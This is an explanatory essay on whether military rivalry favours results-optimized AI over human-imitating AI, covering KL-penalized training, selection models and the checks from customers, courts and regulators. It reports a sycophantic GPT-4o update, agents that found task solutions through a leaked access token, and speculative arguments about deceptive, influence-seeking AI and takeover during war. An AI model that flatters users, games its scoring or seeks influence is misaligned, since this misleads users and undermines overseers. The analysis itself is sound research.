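# Does rivalry between states favour results-driven AI more than consumer markets do?

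## Imitating people or pursuing results: two kinds of AI and the claim about states

Developers use two kinds of training to build today's AI systems. In one, a system learns to predict what people write or do, and so comes to behave roughly as they would. In the other, it tries different actions, and training reinforces those that get good results. The two can lead to very different behavior when the highest-scoring action is one most people would hold back from.

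One claim based on that difference is that rivalry between states pushes harder than consumer markets do towards AI trained for measurable results, and away from AI that inherits human restraint by imitating people. Restraint here means a disposition to hold back from an action that would score well, whether out of doubt, law, mercy or fear of escalation. The claim is contested, partly because it combines several statements about war, markets and machine learning, and someone can accept some of them and reject the rest.

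### Learning from people and learning from results

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict text. Its developers split a very large amount of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It learns grammar and manners this way, without anyone writing down the rules. If people mostly answer angry letters politely and occasionally with threats, a good predictor will do the same in about the same proportion.

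The method works on actions too. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on the moves of human chess games from the website Lichess, so the models learned what players of widely varying strength tend to do. Developers often add supervised fine-tuning, a further round of imitation in which the model learns to reproduce a smaller set of demonstrations picked for quality. An imitation-grounded AI is a system whose behaviour stays close to what people would write or do, because it learned by predicting or copying them.

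A model that imitates people can repeat their mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half its answers.

Reinforcement learning is the usual remedy. The model produces an attempt, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The score may come from a program that checks whether code passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. In the chess experiment, this stage consisted of puzzles. A model scored 1 if all its moves matched the known solution and 0 otherwise, regardless of how human the moves looked. Enough training of this kind produces an outcome-optimized AI, a system that developers trained or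 chose for the measured results of its actions, whether or not those actions resemble what a person would do.

The purest examples of results-driven AI come from board games. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, began by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaZero skipped that step and learned by playing against itself. This isn't yet practical for language. Shen and colleagues explain that a model could write so many different things that one starting from random behaviour almost never earns a reward to learn from. Developers therefore start reinforcement learning from a model that already imitates human writing. An outcome-optimized language model is an imitator that this training has changed, by a little or a lot.

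### Putting a price on the distance

The standard way to control that distance is to charge for it. Developers keep a copy of the imitation model for reference and train the system to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(system ‖ imitation model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the system's probabilities have drifted from the imitator's. It is the logarithm of the system's probability for an action divided by the imitator's, averaged over the actions the system chooses. It is zero when the two behave identically and rises when the system favours things that people rarely do. The developers set β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, says that β "prices movement away from the reference distribution".

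According to another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual reason for the penalty is that a system that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues add that a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and that the penalty also keeps the system from converging on a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

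probability of an action = imitation probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. The objective can be rearranged into a fixed number minus β times the divergence between the system and the distribution in the formula. A divergence is never below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same, so no other choice does as well. Physicists know the expression as the Boltzmann distribution, with β in the place of temperature. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as a case of updating beliefs: the imitation model is the prior, and the reward is evidence that shifts it.

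Suppose that people facing a military decision choose a ruthless plan 1% of the time and a restrained plan 99% of the time. The ruthless plan scores 2 and the restrained plan 1. At β = 1, the ruthless plan gets a weight of 0.01 × e², or about 0.074, and the restrained plan gets 0.99 × e, or about 2.69. The system therefore picks the ruthless plan about 2.7% of the time, not far from the human rate. At β = 0.1, the same difference in score multiplies the human odds of choosing the ruthless plan by e¹⁰, roughly 22,000, and the system picks it about 99.6% of the time.

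The people and the scores are unchanged. Going from 1% to 99.6% raises the average score by about 1 and produces a divergence of about 4.6. The penalty is β times this divergence, so at β = 1 it is 4.6 and outweighs the gain, while at β = 0.1 it is only 0.46 and the move is a net improvement.

| β | Ruthless plan that people choose 1 time in 100 | Ruthless plan that people choose 1 time in a million |
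|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a plan that hardly anyone would choose. The rarer a ruthless plan is among people, the larger the advantage in score it needs to become the likelier choice, but that advantage grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. It is about 4.6β in the first case and 13.8β in the second, so making the plan ten thousand times rarer just triples the advantage it needs. Only an action with an imitation probability of exactly zero remains impossible at every β. The formula also depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so a developer who multiplies every reward by ten because winning matters more gets the same system as one who divides β by ten.

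The result depends heavily on how plans are scored. If the reward is simply pass or fail and both plans pass, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the human ratio of 99 to 1 is unchanged at any β above zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case. As β shrinks towards zero, the ideal solution is the imitation model restricted to its successful answers. The ruthless plan becomes relatively more likely only where it scores higher or the restrained plan fails the test. The paper also predicts that a real network often can't represent the ideal solution, and that a small β then tends to push it towards a handful of successful answers, losing most of the human variety.

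### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued that machine learning favours goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, but this method fails for someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Helping Bob requires understanding what one is doing and why it should turn out well. Christiano drew the same contrast between other pairs of goals, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime.

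Institutions have always found it easier to pursue what they can measure. Christiano argued that machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and search far larger spaces of possible actions than people can. He predicted that society would use proxies (measurable quantities in place of goals that are hard to measure), and that under enough optimization the proxies would stop matching the goals. People would notice and fix the proxies for a while, but the fixes would eventually become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and people would hand that work over to trial and error as well. He did not expect an obvious moment of failure, since the visible indicators would mostly look fine.

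The second half of his argument concerned systems that seek influence. Training searches over many possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing so would help it get deployed and trusted. He thought an unrecoverable breakdown would probably come during a period of strain, such as a conflict between states.

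Critics replied that people and organisations already chase what they can measure, and that a generally intelligent machine should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that his point need not hold for all AI. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with a few particular technologies, which try many things and do more of what works.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) later described a pressure that would push developers further in this direction. He argued that the less people understand a field, or the less time they have to follow what an AI system is doing in it, the more they will judge the system by what happens when they follow its advice. He expected AI systems to do much of the fighting in a future war, because decisions come fast and one side often complicates a conflict on purpose. He called his conclusions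 speculative and put their likelihood at "tens of percent".

Imitation looked like a way around these problems because it needs no measure of success. A system that copies a conscientious adviser picks up much of what the adviser cares about, including things nobody could define or score. But a system that copies human behaviour has trouble doing better than humans. Christiano's proposal was meant to overcome this limit. Developers train an assistant to imitate a person, who then delegates work to many copies of it. They train a new assistant to imitate the whole team and repeat the process, so each generation copies something more capable than the last. One commenter pointed out that the scheme's safety depends on the copying, and that the old problem comes back if the team instead hands out rewards for the next assistant to maximize.

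Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue most forcefully for imitation. They say that no one has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that seized control and then let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly. They also rebut six counter-arguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator with its own goals. One is that predicting well requires deciding what to think about, that the subroutine making those decisions has accuracy as its goal, and that controlling the world makes almost any goal easier to reach. Cohen and Hutter answer that accuracy on the next prediction is a very short-term goal, and that the subroutine would have no reason to model its choices as affecting anything outside the computation, since they have never had a visible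 effect there. However, their thesis is about extinction, and a good imitator of people would still reproduce some of the brutality of human wars.

### What current training does to the distinction

Developers now combine both methods in one system, often in several rounds. One example is a family of open models that a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in November 2026 and documented fully in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest model first learned to predict the next token on about 15 trillion tokens. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each specialist acted in an environment, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team merged the specialists into one model and finished with another round of imitation, using demonstrations that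 targeted the remaining weaknesses.

The reinforcement learning in this recipe used no KL penalty, so β in the formula was zero. With β at zero, perfect optimization would produce a model whose behavior depended only on the score, but real training starts from the imitator and stops long before that point. In this recipe, reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the final round of training on demonstrations took 8.6.

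*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, at the places in a text where the two differed most. Under one method without a KL penalty, only about 5% of the tokens the trained model newly favoured had started with a probability below 1%, and under another method almost none had. This suggests that training mostly promotes options that were already plausible under the original, imitative model. Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly amplified correct moves the model already preferred, but on hard ones it brought up correct moves that had been nearly absent and reinforced some wrong ones.

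The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because a token is only a small part of a plan. If a person would take each step of a twenty-step plan half the time, they would carry out the whole plan about once in a million times. Training can therefore combine ordinary steps into very unusual conduct. Results may well come to play a larger part, too. In the chess experiments, the share of computing power best spent on reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for one small model.

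Two further details in *K2-Horizon* blur the distinction between imitating people and pursuing results. About 10 trillion tokens of the text prepared for the prediction stage were synthetic, produced by data pipelines rather than human writers, so even "imitation" there is partly imitation of machines. The team also rewarded the model for declining to answer some questions. On questions the model could answer, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and declining 0.25; on questions it ought to decline, only declining earned anything. Results-based training can therefore produce caution under doubt if developers choose to score it, but the score doesn't protect against loopholes nobody has anticipated. For example, an access token that the team had placed in its training environments turned out to open its private code repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks.

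So hardly any current language model purely imitates people or purely pursues results. Models differ in how much weight the measured result carries when it conflicts with what a person would have done, and the claim about states is best read as a claim about whether competition raises or lowers that weight.

### The claim in six premises

Christiano's 2019 argument mentioned rivalry between states only in passing. He expected states that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily. Most of his argument applied equally to companies, and he thought firms optimizing for profit would end up manipulating their customers. The claim about states is that security competition favours results-driven AI more than consumer markets do. Security competition means rivalry between states over military power, intelligence and strategic position, with no authority above them to enforce rules. The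 actors in it are security buyers, meaning military and intelligence agencies that buy, commission or build AI. The claim consists of six premises.

1. Rivalry between states punishes falling behind more than consumer markets do.
2. Security buyers face fewer checks than companies that sell to the public, such as customers who leave, courts and regulators.
3. Security buyers' success is judged by measurable results.
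4. Systems optimized for those results beat imitation-grounded ones, partly by shedding restraint.
5. Security buyers will therefore choose the optimized systems.
6. Neither agreement between states nor military doctrine will stop this. (Doctrine is a military's official rules and teaching on how its forces fight and who may decide what.)

The comparison with markets depends on the statements about punishment and checks, because everything else on the list could apply to a bank or an online retailer as well as to an air force. "Punishes" is ambiguous. Falling behind might harm a state more than a firm, happen more often, or show sooner, and theories of selection treat these differently.

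The premise about performance asserts both that optimized systems beat imitators and that they win at least partly because they don't hold back. The first could be true without the second, if optimized systems are faster and more accurate but hold back in all the same places. The claim requires the second as well, as in the worked example, where the ruthless plan's only advantage was one extra point of score. Evidence is needed to establish whether restraint lowers scores in war, because the formula takes the scores as given.

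Concluding that buyers will choose the system that performs best also assumes that they want what the score measures. An army may also want a system that follows orders, and one that pursues a target by whatever means score best may not. The last premise is about remedies. Someone could accept the other five and still expect rival governments to agree on limits, or a single government to impose them on its own forces and suppliers.

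## What it means for competition to select, and how to compare its strength

Punishment for falling behind affects which kind of AI becomes more common only through selection, by removing the losers' systems, leading others to copy the winners, or changing what buyers choose. Its effect depends on frequency as well as severity, so a severe but rare punishment can select less strongly than a mild one that occurs every month. Losing a war is usually worse than losing customers, but that alone doesn't establish the first premise, that rivalry between states punishes falling behind more than consumer markets do.

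### Elimination, copying and anticipation

The simplest way competition selects is by elimination. When a firm goes bankrupt or an army overruns a state, the loser's practices disappear with it, and nobody has to understand why it lost. Competition also selects through copying. Survivors try to imitate the winners, though they have to guess which of the winners' many habits mattered.

Competition can also select through buyers who anticipate defeat. A defence ministry imagines a future war and buys the system it believes would win. This can happen at every annual budget because no war has to take place, but the ministry's beliefs can be wrong. In the late 1950s, many American politicians wanted more missiles to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead.

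Kenneth Waltz relied mainly on elimination and copying in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), an influential book on relations between states. He argued that states must look after themselves, and that those that do it badly suffer. John Mearsheimer stresses in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that this account doesn't depend on leaders being rational. Waltz assumed that states often ignore the balance of power, and that those that "conform to accepted and successful practices more often rise to the top".

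The reasoning comes from economics, where selection can work even if a firm has no idea why its methods are profitable, so long as unprofitable firms close. Waltz also expected rivals to copy the military innovations of the most capable state, until the great powers' weapons looked much alike. Selection among states depends mostly on copying, because states have no offspring and a good practice can otherwise spread only when a conqueror expands.

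The political scientist Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to technology under the name "military–economic adaptationism". People shape the technologies they use, and a society may reject a machine or weapon it dislikes. Dafoe argues that economic and military competition limit these choices, and that whether the choices or the limits stand out depends largely on the scale of analysis. He treats the two kinds of competition together, so his theory gives no reason to think that military competition constrains technology more than economic competition does.

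Rivalry may also work through anticipation. States get most of their technology from abroad, and Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states affects how willing leaders are to speed up its adoption. On this view, countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. If that is right, rivalry can change what governments buy even during a long peace.

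### When rivalry improves weapons

Rivalry between states has often failed to produce better weapons. Gunpowder came from China, and armies across Asia and the Middle East used it expertly, yet by the eighteenth century Europeans dominated the technology. Historians have often credited competition for this. The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that competition alone can't explain Europe's lead. He argues that western Europe had a peculiar form of competition, a winner-take-all tournament that gave rulers reason to spend heavily on improving gunpowder weapons.

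A simple version of such a tournament has two rulers who may fight over a prize worth P. Entering the contest costs each of them a fixed amount b, for an army and the taxes to support it. Each then chooses how much to spend, z, at a political cost of c per unit, and a ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total spending. If both fight, the first ruler can expect

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

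When each ruler chooses the best reply to the other, their combined spending comes to P/(c₁ + c₂). The ruler with the higher cost, say the second, gains from fighting only if

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

If the two rulers have equal costs, the prize must be worth at least four times the fixed cost for the second ruler to do better by competing than by staying out. If he finds it three times as hard to raise money, the prize must be worth at least sixteen times the fixed cost. A lopsided rivalry can therefore produce less military effort than a close one, however much the weaker side fears the stronger.

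Spending leads to innovation because rulers learn by fighting. Each war gives them more chances to find an improvement, and their rivals copy the best ones before the next war. Progress therefore requires rulers to fight often, over valuable prizes and against opponents of similar strength. They must also be able to raise large sums cheaply, spend the money on the new technology, and be free to copy one another's advances. In Hoffman's account, political incentives and military conditions kept a tournament like this from developing elsewhere. China, for instance, directed much of its military effort at nomadic horsemen, against whom early firearms were of limited use.

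Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, admires Hoffman's work but doubts one of its premises. Hoffman held that military competition was especially intense in Europe, largely because its rulers grew up seeing glory as a main reason for war. Turchin points to Alexander, Caesar and Chinggis Khan, and expects sources in non-European languages to show the same motive elsewhere. Even if he is right, the tournament model still works as a list of conditions, because states whose rulers all sought glory would still differ in taxation, opponents and copying.

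Great powers today meet some of these conditions. They spend enormous sums and watch each other closely, but they rarely fight one another, and nuclear weapons have made war between them far more destructive. The tournament model supports a conditional version of the first premise, that rivalry puts strong pressure on states to improve military technology when contests are frequent, close and informative.

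### How often states lose everything

Elimination among states is rare. In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, one state died every three years on average. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so the death rate was about 0.5% a year. In rich countries, about 8 to 10% of firms close in a typical year, so even in this violent period a state was perhaps fifteen to twenty times less likely to disappear than a firm is. However, most firms that close are small, and the few companies that build leading AI models may be much less likely to close.

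Waltz noted in 1979 that many firms die and few states do. He said he would bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM over the next hundred years. His list of states also included the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991 without being conquered.

Elimination favours military strength only if weaker states are more likely to die. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, tested this with event history analysis, which estimates how different factors change the risk of an event over time. She found the link between power and survival "tenuous". States located between two rivals were significantly more likely to die than other states, because each rival feared that the other would seize the territory first. Poland, for example, disappeared for over a century after Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it. Even a well-armed state can die in that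 position. Also, about half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back.

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. In her book *State Death*, Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest that the United States backed. In a 2022 essay, she also credits the fear of nuclear war and the growth of trade, which let countries obtain foreign resources without invading. Powerful states kept overthrowing foreign governments, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956, but they mostly left borders unchanged.

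Elimination may matter more than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, the usual lists of nineteenth-century states omit much of Africa and Asia. According to Rorotoko's *Before Colonization* (2025), a new dataset that fills these gaps contains more states in 1825 than exist today, and records mass state death as European colonial rule spread. One side in the colonial wars often had much better weapons, so a state's survival may well depend on its technology when the gap is large. Second, the norm against conquest may be weakening. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that if Russia keeps Ukrainian territory, and especially if other states recognize the transfer, more powers may be tempted to try the same.

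Copying also depends on contests, which are infrequent. There were 199 international wars between 1816 and 2002, counting wars of colonial conquest and liberation, or about one a year worldwide. Most armed forces therefore go decades without a serious test. They can run exercises and study other countries' wars, but an exercise tests only what its designers thought to include. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had hardly ever fired with a live warhead. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy didn't correct the faults until late 1943.

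Militaries may find it especially hard to learn about AI in peacetime. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) argues that the deepest military changes probably come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, while most theories of military innovation focus on narrower ones such as aircraft carriers. Comparing a force reorganized around a general-purpose technology with one that hasn't been is harder than comparing two torpedoes on a test range, because training, supply and command all change at once.

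### Counting the rounds

Strength of selection is how fast competition changes the share of each kind of system. A simple way to measure it uses odds, meaning the share of one kind divided by the share of the other. If outcome-optimized AI makes up 10% of the systems in use and imitation-grounded AI 90%, the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose each round of competition multiplies the odds by 1 + s, where s is the favoured type's advantage per round. Then

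odds after n rounds = starting odds × (1 + s)ⁿ

A round is any occasion when users keep, drop or switch systems in response to how well the systems perform, such as a subscription renewal or the end of a war. Nobody has measured s for either kind of competition, so the following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

A market can change faster than a security contest even if its advantage per round is a tenth as large, because its rounds can be more frequent. In both of the following hypothetical examples, outcome-optimized AI starts with a 10% share. In a market with monthly rounds and an advantage of s = 0.05, one round raises that share to only about 10.5%, but the 120 rounds in ten years multiply the odds by about 349 and raise the share to about 97%. In a security contest with s = 0.5 and one round every two years, ten years contain only five rounds, which multiply the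 odds by about 7.6 and raise the share to about 46%.

War can reverse the order by making rounds of selection more frequent, as in Ukraine, where battlefield results soon reach drone builders. If s stayed at 0.5 and rounds came weekly, the security contest would pass the market's ten-year share in 15 weeks. A week of fighting probably reveals less than a whole war, so s should be smaller. Even at the market's s of 0.05, though, weekly rounds would raise the share from 10% to 58% in a year, while the market would reach 17%.

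| Invented case | Advantage per round | Rounds | Share after two years | Time to grow from 10% to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer market | 0.05 | monthly | 26% | just under 4 years |
| Security contest in peace | 0.5 | every two years | 14% | 12 years |
| Security contest in war, small advantage | 0.05 | weekly | 95% | about 11 months |
| Security contest in war, large advantage | 0.5 | weekly | over 99.9% | 6 weeks |

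The fair way to compare contests is to multiply the number of rounds per year by the natural logarithm of 1 + s. This gives 0.59 for the market, 0.20 for the peacetime security contest and 2.5 for the war with the small advantage. A peacetime contest with a round every two years would need an s of about 2.2 to match the market, so each round would have to more than triple the odds.

Defence ministries choose systems in anticipation of war, and they do so far more often than they fight, which adds rounds of selection. If they reconsidered their choices every year, they would need s = 0.8 to match the market, which is still a large advantage but easier to imagine than 2.2. An occasional war can also outweigh a long peace. Eight years of the peacetime contest followed by two years of war at s = 0.05 bring the share to about 99%, slightly more than the market reaches in the same ten years.

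The advantage can also change over time. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI research could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human deliberation and institutional schedules speed up much less. At ten times the present rate, two years between rounds would contain twenty years of progress. A state that chose badly could then be a generation behind by the next round, which would make s larger. Rapid progress could therefore strengthen selection between states even if wars became no more common.

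The most doubtful assumption is that both contests favour the same kind of system. If customers leave a company whose AI behaves ruthlessly, s is negative in the market. At s = −0.05, monthly rounds would reduce outcome-optimized AI from 10% to about 0.02% in ten years. Frequent rounds would then favour restrained systems, and even a slow security contest that mildly favoured ruthless systems would do more to spread them than the market would. The sign of s matters more than its size, and it depends on the checks that each kind of buyer and seller faces.

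### Natural selection or breeding

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition would produce AI that is selfish as well as effective. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, since developers build different models, abandon the less successful ones and base new models on old ones. Natural selection usually favours organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources, and Hendrycks expected the same of AI. He thought competition between companies or countries would lead people to hand more and more decisions to the most effective agents, which would tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morality.

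In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, because people often prevent dogs that attack them from reproducing. The predictions about selfishness come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, so Boudry and Friederich compare the process to domestication. They add that AI developers borrow freely from one another and redesign systems in large leaps, whereas evolution in nature mostly works through small changes along separate lines of descent.

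Boudry and Friederich also cite the history of airlines and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and an airline that neglects it can lose its reputation or go bankrupt. Nuclear power has become safer too, contrary to early predictions that competition would erode standards. They conclude that competition needn't make a technology more dangerous if consumer preferences, regulation and liability determine what wins.

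One objection is that an intelligent system might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. Another objection is that developers don't understand the insides of their systems. They reply that breeders didn't understand genes either, though they admit that breeding in ignorance sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous. They do agree with Hendrycks that selfish AI systems would be likely to emerge if systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations.

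This reply is persuasive against the idea that competition must produce selfish machines, but it is much less reassuring about military AI. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army that keeps whichever systems are most lethal is domesticating AI in their sense, just as some breeders select dogs for viciousness. "Domesticated", they write, "should not be equated with 'safe.'" Passengers, courts and regulators made flying safer, but whether armies face similar pressures is disputed.

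The claim about states also requires less than Hendrycks's argument does. Developers only have to keep the versions of outcome-optimized AI that score best. The AI need not want to survive or dominate anyone, and nobody has to want less restraint. Darwin distinguished deliberate breeding from "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they value without intending to change the breed. If restrained systems hit fewer targets in a trial, officials who look only at the number of hits will select against restraint without noticing. Officials could also notice the effect and change the test, which never happens in blind selection.

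### What "stronger" has to mean

Rivalry between states is clearly stronger than market competition in one sense, because the worst possible loss is larger. A defeated state may lose its government, its territory or much of its population, and no company can suffer anything comparable. But the size of a loss isn't a term in the odds formula, so it can affect the odds only by changing s or the number of rounds, most plausibly because buyers anticipate defeat.

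A buyer who compares costs and benefits will switch to a new system if

reduction in the chance of defeat × loss from defeat > cost of switching

Suppose switching to results-driven AI means a loss of 5 units, including the value of any restraint the buyer gives up. A firm that would lose 50 units by falling behind should switch only if switching cuts its chance of falling behind by more than 10 percentage points. A state that would lose 5,000 units should switch for any cut above 0.1 of a percentage point. Fear of a huge loss can therefore make a state adopt systems whose advantage is slight or uncertain. The same reasoning can also favour caution, because a government that fears defeat has reason to fear the huge losses from a war that a system might start by mistake. Rival governments may also have reason to hold back together.

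For the claim to hold, "stronger" must mean faster, so that rivalry between states raises the odds of outcome-optimized AI more each year than consumer markets do, after all checks on both have taken effect. The size of the worst loss doesn't establish this. Neither does the history of state death, because elimination has been rare and more closely tied to location than to power. The first premise is plausible for a long war with rapid feedback, and for a peace in which frightened governments often reconsider what they buy. In a quiet peace with slow procurement, a consumer market that rewarded the same systems would probably change faster.

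## How customers, courts and regulators restrain commercial AI

Consumer markets give developers frequent feedback, but this feedback spreads ruthless systems only if s, the per-round advantage of outcome-optimized AI, is positive. Customers who leave, courts that award damages, regulators and bad publicity can all lower s by penalizing bad conduct. The second premise, that security buyers face fewer checks than companies that sell to the public, matters only if these checks do restrain companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has by now faced all of these checks.

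### Customers who leave

A dissatisfied user can switch to a rival's chatbot in minutes. Users who stay also have some influence, because a company that ignores complaints can expect to lose users eventually. Both kinds of pressure depend on users being able to tell that something is wrong.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company uses several reward signals at once in reinforcement learning, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

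The update did well in most of its tests before release, and a small number of real users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the good results from users. It released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior, and they changed its standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

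By then users were complaining loudly. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. OpenAI did not mention losing customers in its own accounts of the episode, so fear of losing them, or embarrassment, probably mattered more than any actual losses.

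Customers had also helped to cause the problem, because the update rewarded answers they approved of. A thumbs up is the kind of proxy Christiano warned about, because it records what a user likes at that moment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concedes that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what people want from an adviser, but it is slower and harder to measure.

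Customers sometimes reward restraint directly. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic then rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts. However, these customers were rewarding a usage restriction, a supplier's limit on what a customer may do with a model, rather than more restrained conduct by the model itself. A few days of downloads are also weak evidence of lasting loyalty.

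### Courts that award damages

Liability can make a company pay for harm that its customers didn't foresee. Suppose a feature earns $20 million and causes $100 million of harm. A company that cares only about money will remove it if it expects to pay for more than a fifth of the harm. The share it pays depends on how many victims sue, whether they can prove what caused the harm, and how much a court awards them.

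Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Hers was one of the first prominent suits over a death linked to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, and in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle. The settlement leaves open whether the law makes a chatbot's developer responsible for such a death.

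Many more families have since sued OpenAI. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a June 2026 suit in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive, and so in effect practised medicine without a licence.

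*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix 2026) reports eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. The states filed separately but used the same lawyers and many identical passages. Many of their accusations resemble those that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled in August. In the same October week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits in San Francisco, one accusing OpenAI of negligence in the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who lived in Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that ChatGPT had made his son believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

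When KQED published that article on December 1, 2026, the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. They have to show that the chatbot, and not only the person's existing troubles, caused a death. Lawsuits are also slow: Garcia's took fifteen months to reach a settlement, while OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model within four days. If each round of selection had to wait for a verdict, there would be very few rounds. Liability therefore has to work mainly by making companies anticipate lawsuits, much as defence ministries act on the fear of a future war.

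### Regulators before and after a release

Regulators can require tests before anyone gets hurt, and require reports and impose fines afterwards. By late 2026, two laws apply some measures of both kinds to the most capable general-purpose models.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

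Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now run its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model's sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

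Neither law requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose model. The developer makes the first judgement about risk, and the regulator checks it. OpenAI responded to both laws on May 28, 2026, with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet the new requirements. Under the framework, the company may assess risks during development and after release, partly by monitoring models in use and investigating serious incidents.

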